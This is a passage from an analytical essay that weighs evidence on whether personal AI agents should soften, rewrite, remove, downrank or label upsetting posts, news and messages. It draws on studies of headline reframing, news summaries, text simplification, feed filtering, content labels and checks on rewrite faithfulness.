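The headline experiments measured trust, though, while the woman's complaint is about insults. She could find a milder word less unpleasant without trusting her neighbour any more. Participants didn't rate their distress, and the ten headlines all came from one outlet and were chosen because conservatives disliked them. The null result for word swaps is therefore a reason for caution about light edits in general, but it doesn't prove they can't make a feed more bearable.

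### Models that expect their own edits to work

Feroz and Kunst also used AI models to simulate the readers, giving each simulated reader the age, race, gender and attitudes of a real participant. In the first experiment, real participants had shown no response, but six OpenAI models all predicted significant improvements on every measure. In the second, reported bias fell by 0.96 points among o3-mini's simulated conservatives, compared with 0.34 among real ones. Three of the models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly. Newer models weren't more accurate. GPT-5 produced the largest overestimates on three of the four measures.

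This is a problem for any agent that, like DIY-MOD, chooses its edits by predicting how its user will react. DIY-MOD uses GPT-4o, one of the six models, to predict how safe the user will feel. GPT-4o's record in the preference study suggests that it can rank edits tolerably well. But a model may well be too optimistic about whether an edit is worth making at all, especially a light edit, and the simplest remedy is to ask the user.

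### Cooler news and rephrased abuse

Millions of people already have access to software that softens what they read, whether or not they want it to. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), Xia, Batorski and colleagues collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the AI tools in Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. On average, the tools toned down 56.1 percent of the articles that expressed anger and added anger to only 2.3 percent of the others. The articles fully supported 82.8 percent of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted 2.5 percent. The rest contained something the researchers' method couldn't verify from the article.

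These results are fairly encouraging for rewriting. Edge toned down anger most often, in 73 percent of angry articles, and was also the most accurate of the three, so making a text calmer doesn't have to make it less accurate. But Edge also made 53 percent of right-leaning articles and only 34 percent of left-leaning ones more neutral, which no reader had asked it to do. A summary can also omit the article's main point even if every sentence in the summary is supported.

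Fear was harder to remove than anger. The tools reduced it in 21.2 percent of the articles that expressed it and introduced it into 11.7 percent of those that didn't. One possible reason is that anger often comes from the writer's choice of words, while fear often comes from the events being reported, such as a flood. If so, rewriting will suit people who are tired of hostility better than people who are anxious about the news.

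Rewriting seems to suit the targets of abuse least of all. In *Ignorance is Not Bliss*, Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 23 disabled social media users three ways of handling a comment that contained slurs and accused someone of faking a disability. One was an AI rephrasing and the other two were content warnings, one of which named the type of abuse. Most participants disliked the rephrasing, calling it fake and patronising, and one described it as "diet ableism". Most preferred the warnings.

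Their objection is consistent with the premises of the argument for rewriting. The accusation itself was hurtful, so a polite version kept the harm, and the comment contained little else worth saving. Its value was largely in the original wording, which some people wanted so that they could report the abuser or judge whether they were in danger. Heung and colleagues asked small groups about mock-ups, and their participants were imagining hatred directed at themselves. The woman with the Mill Road problem is only a bystander to her neighbour's insults, so she loses less by missing the exact words.

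### Rewriting difficult text

The best experimental support for rewriting comes from texts that are difficult rather than distressing. A patient reading a medical paper may learn more from a version that contains less information. Blackwell's ideal reader could extract everything from the original, however badly written, but a real patient can't.

Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, ran a large randomised trial of rewriting at Google. A Gemini model simplified 31 passages from fields such as biomedicine, law, finance and literature. To keep the simplifications accurate, the researchers refined the model's instructions over 824 rounds, using an automatic checker that broke each original into separate claims and penalised the model for every claim it lost, invented or distorted. Then 4,563 people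 with no background in their assigned field read the original passages, the simplified ones or both, and answered multiple-choice questions.

Readers of the simplified text answered 48.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3 percent for readers of the original. The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical papers and much smaller in the other fields. The gain was largest, at 38 points, for a question about a lung disease. The original said that the lungs keep "unexpectedly preserved lung volumes" while "gas exchange is impaired", whereas the simplified version said that the lungs can't exchange gases properly. Overall, readers of the simplified text still did better when they couldn't look back at the text while answering.

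Readers' confidence rose more consistently than their accuracy. It rose significantly in five of the six fields, while most of the gains in accuracy were modest, and Guidroz and colleagues warn against treating confidence as a measure of comprehension. A reader who thinks she has understood a text has little reason to check the original. Accuracy fell on some questions after simplification, and the trial was too small to tell whether that was due to chance or distortion. But the participants were paid survey-takers with no particular interest in the texts, so people who want to understand a diagnosis might gain more.

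More recent studies have mostly relied on people's own ratings of how well they understand. In *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) pooled 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports. Patients and other lay readers rated their understanding at 4.04 out of 5 for the simplified reports and 2.16 for the originals. About 7.2 percent of the simplified reports contained an error, and 0.9 percent contained a clinically significant one, though the second figure rests on only two studies. That rate of serious errors may be tolerable if a doctor checks the reports first, but it is harder to accept from an agent that rewrites a patient's inbox with nobody checking.

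*Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised experiments with 1,000 people in South Korea. Participants read about software for treating insomnia or nicotine dependence, either in the manufacturer's words or in a version simplified by GPT-4o. In the insomnia experiment, perceived understanding rose from 1.29 to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 4 with the simplified text, and barely changed with the original. The experiments did not test what participants had learned. The simplified version also had clearer paragraphs and highlighted key points, while the original was plain text, so the layout may explain some of the gain.

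Trials in ordinary care are only beginning. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes two planned trials in neurosurgery, where patients would receive a plain-language version of their documents before seeing the doctor.

Simplification is a favourable case for rewriting. The goal is clear because readers want everything the original says. Guidroz and colleagues also expect readers to highlight difficult passages themselves and read the simpler version alongside the original. An agent that softens a feed has a vaguer goal and usually replaces the original with its own version.

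### Whether readers come back

The premise that people will engage with what they used to avoid has the least evidence. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh report that DIY-MOD's users felt able to look at posts and communities they had been avoiding, and one called the tool "life-impacting". But each person used it for about an hour with a researcher watching, and had volunteered because of a problem the tool was meant to solve. Nobody randomly assigned users to rewriting or ordinary hiding, although researchers have tested hiding alone in large trials, including two with 200,000 Nextdoor users in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026). Without that comparison, it's impossible to tell how much of the relief came from rewriting rather than from having any working filter.

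Rashed and Jahanbakhsh also hope that softer wording could help people read political opponents they would otherwise scroll past. The experiment with reframed headlines offers some support, since conservatives said they were more open to the liberal view. But this openness was self-reported, and the experiment didn't record whether anyone would click on the article or read it to the end. Feroz and Kunst also point out that the same technique would make readers more open to a false story.

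Some readers want this help but feel uneasy about it. In *Are Conversational AI Agents the Way Out?* (2026), immigrants and journalists worked together to design AI news tools. The immigrants wanted an agent that could restore the energy they needed to keep up with hard news, but one participant said it "feels complicated" to use AI to adjust the emotions that news produces.

It's also unclear how reading softened posts for months would affect someone. DIY-MOD borrows from exposure therapy, in which a patient faces a weakened form of what she fears, such as a photograph of a spider, and works up to stronger ones. If softened posts have the same effect, a user might gradually need the filter less. But a therapist raises the intensity on purpose, while a DIY-MOD filter set to run indefinitely keeps the settings the user chose. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that the tool could support unhealthy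 avoidance, and suggest letting users lower the strength of the edits over time.

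## The argument for removing, ranking or labelling instead

The argument for limiting an agent to removing, ranking or labelling posts has three premises. First, these operations leave the author's words intact, so the agent never writes under somebody else's name. Second, their mistakes are missing posts, misplaced posts and wrong labels, which someone can check against the original. Third, they achieve enough of what users want from a filter that rewriting isn't worth the extra risk.

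### Genuine posts and false impressions

The premise about intact words is true by definition, since removal here means removing whole items. But a set of genuine posts can still give a false impression. Suppose 100 neighbours comment on the closure of Mill Road, 60 against it and 40 in favour. The opponents are angrier, so 30 of their comments contain insults, compared with 5 of the supporters'. An agent that removes insults leaves 30 comments against the closure and 35 in favour, and the woman concludes that most of her neighbours support the closure.

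Moving the 35 rude comments to the bottom has the same effect if she stops reading before she reaches them. Labelling them or rewriting them well avoids this, because all 100 opinions stay in view. A rewrite can therefore represent the whole discussion more faithfully than removal does, even though it is less faithful to the individual comments. An agent that removes comments could avoid most of the damage by adding a line such as "35 rude comments hidden, 30 of them against the closure", though it would have to work out which side each comment was on.

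### Whether anyone checks

Removals are much easier to check than rewrites, though this is an advantage only if someone checks them. The reviewer only has to decide whether the removed post matched the user's instructions, rather than compare two texts for differences in meaning.

In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros analysed two trials on Nextdoor, a social network where people join with their real names and addresses and talk to others nearby. In the first trial, which began in 2022, a filter hid a comment if at least one member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a model predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. The filter was on by default for members in the test group, but each post had a switch that showed all the comments. Members used the switch less than 1 percent of the times it appeared.

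These users may have been happy with the filter, or they may not have noticed the switch. Either way, almost nobody would have found a comment that the filter had hidden by mistake. A user who sets up her own filter at least knows that it exists and what it is supposed to do. But she has a reason not to check it, because checking means reading the insults she asked not to see.

A user could check the agent's rules instead of the hidden posts. In *Recommender Systems Should Move Beyond Platform-Centric Ranking toward Personal Agent-Mediated Recommendation*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) argue for personal agents whose policies users can "inspect, revise, or override". The user could also ask a friend or a second model to read a sample of the hidden posts. Either way, the only question for each post is whether it should be hidden.

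### What filtering changed on Nextdoor

Each Nextdoor trial covered 100,000 members, half with the filter and half without. In the first trial, the filter reduced views of offensive comments by only 12 percent, probably because many people had already read a comment by the time someone reported it and the filter hid it.

In the second trial, which started in November 2023, Nextdoor scored posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them. It used the Perspective API, a free Google tool that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and hid from the newsfeed anything that scored 0.70 or more. It also suppressed notifications that would have drawn attention to hidden posts. This time views of offensive posts fell by 95 percent. Offensive comments were harder to keep out, but members with the filter still saw about 70 percent fewer than the control group.

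Neither filter significantly affected how often people visited, how much they read or what they posted, including how many offensive posts and comments they wrote. The only other change was that the comments people read in the second trial became very slightly less toxic on average.

One likely reason is that there was little to hide. In the second trial's control group, only about one in 1,700 post views was of an offensive post. The researchers also examined the earlier behaviour of 40,000 participants and found that 37,172 had seen no offensive content in the previous 30 days, mostly because they hadn't visited. But the 2,828 who had seen some didn't change their behaviour either.

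These trials tested whether hiding offensive content makes people visit more or behave better, which matters to a platform. The woman with the Mill Road problem isn't trying to change how often she visits Nextdoor. Her only goal would be the 95 percent reduction, which Grüning and Katsaros treat as a check that the experiment worked.

The trials can't show how satisfied a user would be with a personal filter. They measured behaviour, but not how participants felt about their neighbours or themselves. The participants also hadn't chosen the filter, and the same toxicity threshold applied to everyone. A filter based on a user's own description of what she dislikes might suit her much better, or might hide far more than she expected.

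### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Some feeds on X contain far more for an agent to filter. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment that the journal *Science* published in 2025. The researchers screened participants to make sure they saw enough political content, and 10.6 percent of the posts in those participants' feeds were politically hostile.

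The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted the feed and sent it to a server, where a language model scored each political post on eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity, such as support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that showed at least four signs counted as hostile. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. The extension didn't change any feeds for the first three days. It then moved hostile posts down for one group and added more for another, while control groups saw their usual feeds.

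People whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower saw 91 percent fewer of them than their control group. Afterwards they rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, about as much as Americans' feelings had cooled over three years. In short surveys inside the feed, they rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. Showing people more hostile posts had roughly the opposite effects. The changes in emotion didn't show up in the survey after the experiment, so they probably fade quickly.

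Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) stresses that the tool removed nothing. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they were cautious about removal because "there might be censorship concerns". But exposure to the downranked posts fell by 91 percent, which means participants hardly ever scrolled far enough to see them. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* wrongly describes the posts as removed, though that is close to what participants experienced.

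The 2024 version of the paper found no significant effect on how much people used X. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the published version found that people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged with the posts they saw at a slightly higher rate. X might count that as a loss, but many users would be glad to spend less time there.

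Experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* point out that the experiment was short, took place during a heated election and included only people who used X in a browser and were willing to install the extension. Participants didn't choose what the extension did, and 74 percent said they had noticed no effect on their experience. This makes the results more convincing as evidence about hostile posts, since people couldn't simply report the improvement they expected, but less informative about whether people would choose and keep such a filter.

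### Rankers that people didn't ask for

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger and longer experiment, was less encouraging about user satisfaction. It tested five ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. The 9,386 participants, all desktop users, saw either their normal feeds or feeds ranked by one of the algorithms.

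On average, the algorithms narrowed the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other party by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X.

Two algorithms accounted for most of the worse experiences. One inserted news stories from 95 outlets, and the other replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. Both showed people things they hadn't asked for, often from accounts they didn't follow. The algorithm closest to what the woman wants moved insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity down the feed and compassionate, curious and well-reasoned posts up. It reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard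 deviations without significantly worsening people's experiences.

That still doesn't show that people liked it, but other studies are more positive. Northwestern University's *Engagement-based algorithms amplify outrage and toxic political content* (2026) describes research on Bluesky in which feeds that reduced contentious content still gave people a positive experience. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) reports that its new order also made the comments seem more trustworthy and interesting. Overall, ranking is very good at keeping unwanted posts out of sight and seems to improve people's mood a little while they read. It is less clear whether they prefer the resulting feed. That probably depends on whether they asked for the change.

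### Whether warnings help

The obvious objection to labelling is that the user still sees the post, and the evidence suggests that warnings don't prepare people for upsetting content. *The use of trigger warnings on social media* summarises six experiments by Sanson and colleagues, who gave students warnings before negative course material and measured their distress, intrusive thoughts and avoidance. The warnings were neither meaningfully helpful nor harmful.

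*Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* summarises an earlier experiment in which 123 undergraduates received a positive, negative or neutral warning before reading a passage about physical and sexual assault. Whichever warning they received, the students were most distressed immediately after reading and less so two days and two weeks later. Those who met the criteria for a provisional diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder were more distressed at all three points.

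These experiments mostly test whether a warning helps people prepare for the material, because the students went on to read or watch it. On social media, a warning can also let people skip a post. *Understanding the Perceptions of Trigger Warning and Content Warning on Social Media* (2025) defines warnings partly by that purpose. But a note above a two-line post doesn't help readers skip it if they take in both at a glance. The agent would have to hide the post until the reader chooses to open it, which is no longer labelling. The disabled users who preferred warnings to rephrased abuse are some evidence that people like to choose whether to see a post.

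A label alone is therefore a poor way to prevent distress. It is more useful when the user wants to see the item and needs to know something about it, such as that a photograph is synthetic or a claim is false.

### What a label does to its neighbours

Labels of that kind also affect how people read unlabelled items. If a reader knows that someone is labelling false stories, she may assume that an unlabelled story has passed a check. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

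Recent experiments have found similar effects with labels for AI-generated images. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge true and false news posts, some with AI-generated images and some with human-made ones. The labels made people less likely to believe false claims that came with AI images, as intended. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images.

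In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labelling only some AI images made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic, and that labels reduced belief in true posts. For *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Germans twelve Instagram-style posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered content. Labels reading "AI-generated" or "Misleading" both reduced the perceived authenticity of AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations, and again had some effect on how authentic unlabelled images seemed.

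Some of this extra trust in unlabelled posts is reasonable. Suppose 20 of every 100 posts are false and an agent correctly labels 12 of them, with no false alarms. Of the 88 posts left, 8 are false, so the chance that an unlabelled post is false has fallen from 20 percent to 9 percent. But the user would be wrong to treat that chance as zero, or to believe a claim because it lacks a label that has nothing to do with accuracy. The labels Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested recorded only how an image was made, so their absence was no reason to believe the claim beside it.

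Removal might not avoid this problem. If the agent hid the 12 false posts, a user who knew about the filter might trust the remaining 88 just as much. This is a guess, because these experiments tested only labels. The effect matters for properties that the woman relies on the agent to detect. It hardly matters for insults, because she can see for herself whether an unlabelled post is rude.

### When the agent judges by the wording

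Removal, ranking and labelling all depend on the agent deciding which items to act on. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, tested how far wording can sway such a decision. They wrote five headlines for each of 60 events, half real and half invented, and asked four Chinese models to rate the severity of each event from one to five. Compared with a plain headline, a headline with emotional wording and an approximate number raised the rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and a positive headline lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52. Ratings for the emotional and positive versions of the same event differed by 1.05 to 1.40 points, depending on the model.

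Suppose a user asks her agent to hide news of serious accidents, and it hides anything it rates 4 or above. A crash that it would rate 3.5 from a plain headline could get a 4 from an emotional one, so the agent would hide one outlet's report and show another's report of the same crash. That might suit someone who is tired of sensational headlines, but not someone who can't bear to read about crashes.

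Zhou and Zhang also found that the bias in the models' severity ratings fell by 54 to 80 percent when the models could read the article as well as the headline. An agent could read the articles linked in a feed, though this would take more time and computing. The figures come from Chinese news headlines and have no confidence intervals, so the size of the bias may well differ elsewhere.

Twenty human readers also rated headlines with a negative verb as more misleading than plain ones, by 0.76 points, compared with 0.33 to 1.06 for the models. The human sample was small, but it suggests that wording would also sway a user who read every headline herself.

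An agent that removes content can misjudge which items to remove, but this doesn't favour rewriting, because a rewriting agent also has to decide which items to change. If a removing agent misjudges a headline, the user misses a genuine report. A rewriting agent that makes the same mistake may tone down a report of a real disaster, and the user will believe the altered version is accurate.

### What takes a removed post's place

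The most serious objection to removal is that it discards whatever was valuable in the post. This matters especially for people like the DIY-MOD interviewees who had already left whole communities to avoid their triggers. But how much users lose depends on what they read instead.

In the earlier comparison between rewriting and removal, removal had a net benefit of zero. That is about right for an inbox, where deleting a message leaves one fewer to read, but in a feed the next post moves up. If the next post has a net benefit of *n*, rewriting is better than removal only when *sv* − *td* is greater than *n*. Suppose a post has a value of 10 and a distress of 10, and a rewrite keeps 90 percent of the value and 30 percent of the distress. The rewrite then has a net benefit of 6 for the user. If the next post has a net benefit of 7, she should want the agent to remove the first post instead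 of rewriting it.

The case for removal is stronger when posts are easy to replace, as in a feed full of strangers' opinions about politics. If an agent removes one insulting post about the election, the user will find another post on the subject below it. Rewriting is more suitable when the item has no substitute. A neighbour may be the only person who mentions that Mill Road closes on Monday, and nobody else is going to send a colleague's message about a noon deadline.

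## What a faithful rewrite must preserve

An edit that removes the distress from a message can also remove the part that mattered, even if it keeps most of the rest. The argument for rewriting depends on an agent being able to remove only the distress. The polite version of the Mill Road post, "I think the people who voted for it were wrong," keeps the news and the neighbour's name. But the neighbour blamed those people, writing that they should be ashamed, and the rewrite only expresses disagreement.

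A rewrite is faithful to the extent that it preserves what the original said, how its author meant it, and who said it. This section divides faithfulness into six parts and gives an invented example of a rewrite that damages each one.

| Part | Original | Unfaithful rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Facts asserted | "Mill Road is closing to cars on Monday." | "Mill Road is closing on Monday." |
| What the author was doing | "Move your van by six or I'll have it towed." | "It would be great if you could move your van by six." |
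| Tone and strength of feeling | "I'm furious about the parking." | "I'm not keen on the parking." |
| Degree of certainty | "The road may reopen in May." | "The road will reopen in May." |
| Emphasis and omission | "Crete was lovely and we swam every day. They found something on my scan." | "We had a lovely time swimming in Crete, and I had a scan." |
| Attribution | "My sister says the bridge is unsafe." | "The bridge is unsafe." |

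There is a fairly clear test for whether a rewrite preserves facts and certainty. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, suggests looking for a situation that the original permits and the rewrite rules out. Changing "may reopen in May" to "will reopen in May" fails this test because only the original allows for the road staying shut until June. We can tell this without knowing when the road will actually reopen. The test also works in reverse. "Mill Road is closing next week" permits a Tuesday closure, which the original rules out, so that rewrite has lost a detail drivers need.

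It is harder to test what the author was doing, because many messages aren't claims. J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) points out that people threaten, promise, apologise and warn by speaking. In the van example, the softened message keeps the request and the deadline but turns a threat into a request for a favour, so the woman finishes her dinner first and her van is towed. The agent could have made the message civil and still warned her by writing, "Please move your van by six. If it's still there, I'll have it towed."

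Complaints lose their urgency in the same way. Suppose she lets out a flat and her tenant writes, "This is the THIRD time I've told you. The boiler is broken and my baby is sleeping in her coat. Fix it TODAY." An agent might produce "The boiler still needs some attention, and it would be good to get it fixed soon." Every statement is true, but she will probably wait until next week to call someone. A faithful version can drop the capitals, but it has to mention the two earlier complaints, the baby sleeping in her coat and the demand for a repair today.

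Apologies and jokes are easier to ruin by rewriting. Changing "I'm sorry I shouted" to "It's a pity there was shouting" removes the apology. "If Dave brings his guitar again, I'm moving to Peru" is an affectionate joke, but an agent looking for hostility might turn it into "I'd prefer Dave not to bring his guitar," which could start a real argument.

When a user asks for softer messages, the agent should change the tone and as little else as possible. But people also use tone to judge how serious a problem is and whether the speaker means what he says, so changing it can damage other parts of the message even if every word stays the same.

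### SoftVoice: the same words in a calmer voice

In February 2026, the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank launched a commercial product that does this. SoftVoice alters the voices of angry customers before call-centre staff hear them. According to SoftBank (2026), the system analyses features such as pitch and intensity during the call and converts aggressive ones into calmer ones without changing the words. It can also play automated warnings to abusive callers. SoftBank had been developing it since at least 2024 under the name "Emotion Canceling".

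In SoftBank's tests, SoftVoice cut an index of perceived anger by more than 30 percent compared with unprocessed audio, with no measurable harm to call quality or to the time operators took. Asia News Network's *Japan's SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026) instead reports a cut of over 30 percent in employees' "mental burdens". SoftBank's claim is more modest, since a voice can sound 30 percent less angry without reducing the operator's stress by the same amount. The index mostly shows that the converter works as designed.

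Keeping a speaker's words doesn't always preserve their meaning, because meaning can also depend on tone. A customer whose engineer has failed to turn up for the third time says, "Oh, brilliant. Thank you so much." The sarcasm is clear in a harsh voice, but a calm voice would make the customer sound grateful. Tone can also help an operator set priorities. If two callers say their heating has been off for three days and only one sounds desperate, the operator might send the day's last engineer to that caller.

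A reasonable reply is that anger is poor evidence of need. Some people shout about a late parcel, while others report a gas leak politely. An operator who can't hear the shouting has to rely on what callers tell her, which might be fairer to the polite ones. She can also ask questions, and if she knows SoftVoice is on, she has less reason to mistake a calm-sounding customer for a satisfied one. An anger meter on her screen would restore much of the lost information without the unpleasant sound.

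In a call centre the words are probably enough most of the time, because callers usually say what has gone wrong, but they are much less likely to be enough in private life. If the woman's sister leaves a voicemail that says only "I'm fine, don't worry about me," her voice conveys most of the message.

A SoftBank official gave Asia News Network another argument for softening: it is often hard to tell harassment from a legitimate complaint. This also applies to personal agents. If an agent blocks a legitimate complaint by mistake, the user never learns about the problem, but a softened complaint still reaches her with its content intact.

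### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's notification summaries replace most of the original words, and they have failed on the most basic parts of faithfulness. The false alert about Luigi Mangione was one of a series, and Pearl (2026) recounts several others in *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*. One summary had the BBC announcing that darts player Luke Littler had won a final he had not yet played. Another had *The New York Times* reporting the arrest of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, when the real news was a warrant for his arrest. A third had *The Washington Post* reporting that US defence secretary Pete Hegseth had lost his job.

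Each false summary also attributed its error to the news outlet, because it appeared under the outlet's name. A BBC spokesperson quoted in TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself* said it was essential that audiences could trust anything "published in our name". Readers who believed the alert would have been misled about Mangione, and those who knew it was false might have trusted the BBC less.

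In January 2025 Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining summaries in italics, as MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reported. The news summaries came back that September with iOS 26. According to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*, users who switch them on see a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." A footer also labels each summary as written by Apple Intelligence, and a tap opens the full text.

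Pearl described the red warning as still in place in August 2026. Lane (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally got smart*, wrote in July that iOS 27 would bring much better models to the iPhone in September, but that companies that send notifications would still be unable to opt out of the summaries. Lane's employer sells notification software, so it has an interest in making senders worry about this. Apple's relations with publishers have improved. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Signs Deals With AP, BBC, and Other Publishers to Bring News*, reported on 30 November that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, will draw on the BBC's reporting and link back to it, but this covers only Siri's answers, not the lock screen summaries.

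The summaries seem more accurate. The reviewer in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* used to find about one error a week and couldn't recall any since the feature returned. This is weak evidence, because a reader notices only errors that are implausible or that he happens to check. He would notice a false report that a defence secretary had been sacked, but probably not a "may" changed to "will".

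Errors of emphasis are even harder to notice. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's on-device model on 200 invented news stories. The model's summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53 percent of the time when the character was white, 64 percent when Black, and over 80 percent when Hispanic or Asian. Any one summary could be accurate, so the bias appears only when someone compares many of them, which no user would do.

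AI Forensics also tested the model on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" (an invented example). In 77 percent of 70,000 cases, the summary assigned the pronoun to one of the two people, and 67 percent of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In a separate set of 900 ambiguous social scenarios, the model invented an association 15 percent of the time. A Google model one-third the size did so only 6 percent of the time, so the small size needed to run on a phone can't fully explain the problem. These tests came before the 2026 models, which may do better.

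### How to check a rewrite

Nobody can compare every rewrite with its original, so developers use automatic checks. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026), which describes a system for toning down emotional text, uses two common ones. One converts the original and the rewrite into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. This similarity score is good for detecting a rewrite that has changed the subject but poor for detecting changes to small words that matter, because a sentence with "not" deleted is still about the same subject.

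The other is an entailment check, in which a model decides whether the original entails the rewrite, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The detoxification system reports only the share of contradictions, which is too lenient. Changing "The road may reopen in May" to "The road will reopen in May" exaggerates the original without contradicting it, so the rewrite counts as neutral and passes.

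A stricter version requires the original to entail everything in the rewrite. This catches the reopening date but misses omissions, because "They found something on my scan" entails "I had a scan". Requiring the rewrite to entail the original as well would catch the omission, but it would also reject nearly every useful summary, since summaries are supposed to leave things out. Neither requirement helps much with "Move your van by six", because entailment applies to statements that can be true or false, and an instruction is neither.

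Question answering comes closer to what a user needs. Software writes questions about the original, such as "When does the road close?", and checks whether the answers are the same in the rewrite. This method misses anything the questions don't cover. Software can easily write questions about names, dates and quantities, but a developer would have to think of adding "What happens if I don't move the van?" and "Is he joking about Dave?"

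The most flexible check is to ask another language model whether the meaning has survived. Kaliutau's experiment found a serious weakness in this method. It took 80 short passages and planted one change in each, such as "some streams" to "all streams" or "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models then judged whether the altered passage kept the original's meaning. In one condition, the planted change was the only difference. In another, a model had also reworded everything around the altered sentence, which itself stayed the same. In the last, the judges saw those rewrites again with a short checklist covering things like qualifications, frequency and cause. Every altered passage should have failed, and these are the shares that each judge wrongly approved:

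| Judge | Planted change alone | Inside a full rewrite | Full rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The judges were much worse at catching the same altered sentence when the text around it had changed too. This is a problem for rewriting agents, because their checkers have to assess full rewrites. Sometimes a judge detected the change but still approved the rewrite. DeepSeek approved one rewrite while calling the change from "often" to "always" a minor shift, then rejected the same rewrite when it had the checklist.

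The checklist is easy to add and works well, though it may make judges too strict. With it, GLM also rejected 8 of 77 harmless passages in which only a heading had changed. Kaliutau didn't test valid full paraphrases, so nobody knows how many good rewrites the checklist would block. Of the 24 rewrites that Kaliutau reviewed, 20 had possibly shifted the meaning in some way besides the planted change. That makes the comparison between the first two columns less clear, but the approvals were still wrong, because the planted change alone was reason enough to reject each passage.

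Human comparison of the original and the rewrite is the usual standard for judging the other methods, but it is slow and people disagree. Raters in the headline experiments thought a factual claim had changed in about a quarter of even the lightest edits, although the model that made them had been instructed not to change any facts. People also have to check specifically for changes in meaning, and the audit of DIY-MOD's text edits did not. Even a careful comparison doesn't always show what the author was doing, as in the guitar example, where only somebody who knows Dave and his friends can be sure.

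### Current error rates

Models now get plain facts right most of the time. The AI browsers' summaries of news articles contradicted their sources in only 2.5 percent of sentences, and about 7 percent of simplified radiology reports contained an error. Error rates for certainty, stance and framing look considerably higher, although the percentages aren't directly comparable because each study counts errors differently.

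The largest errors are in conveying how strongly somebody holds a view. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) asked a model to argue about a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", from one of five positions: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree or disagree strongly. A fresh copy of the model then read the argument and picked the position it expressed. Across 112 propositions, none of the nine models recovered the original position more than 70 percent of the time with ordinary prompts, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

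OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 59 percent overall, and nearly all its errors involved people without strong views. It recovered strong agreement and strong disagreement at least 98 percent of the time and neutrality 70 percent of the time, but plain "agree" only 15 percent of the time and plain "disagree" 14 percent. Telling the model to check its own work and giving it more time to reason raised the overall score to 77.5 percent. Even then, the most common error was turning a moderate view into a strong one.

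These figures probably overstate the danger for a single agent. In the experiment, one model writes a message and another reads it, which fits a neighbour who drafts his posts with AI better than one who types them himself. The difference between "agree" and "agree strongly" is also unclear, and an argument written to support a view will naturally sound convinced. Liu and colleagues also found reversals, which are more serious. For the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", GPT-5.4 sometimes turned agreement into disagreement.

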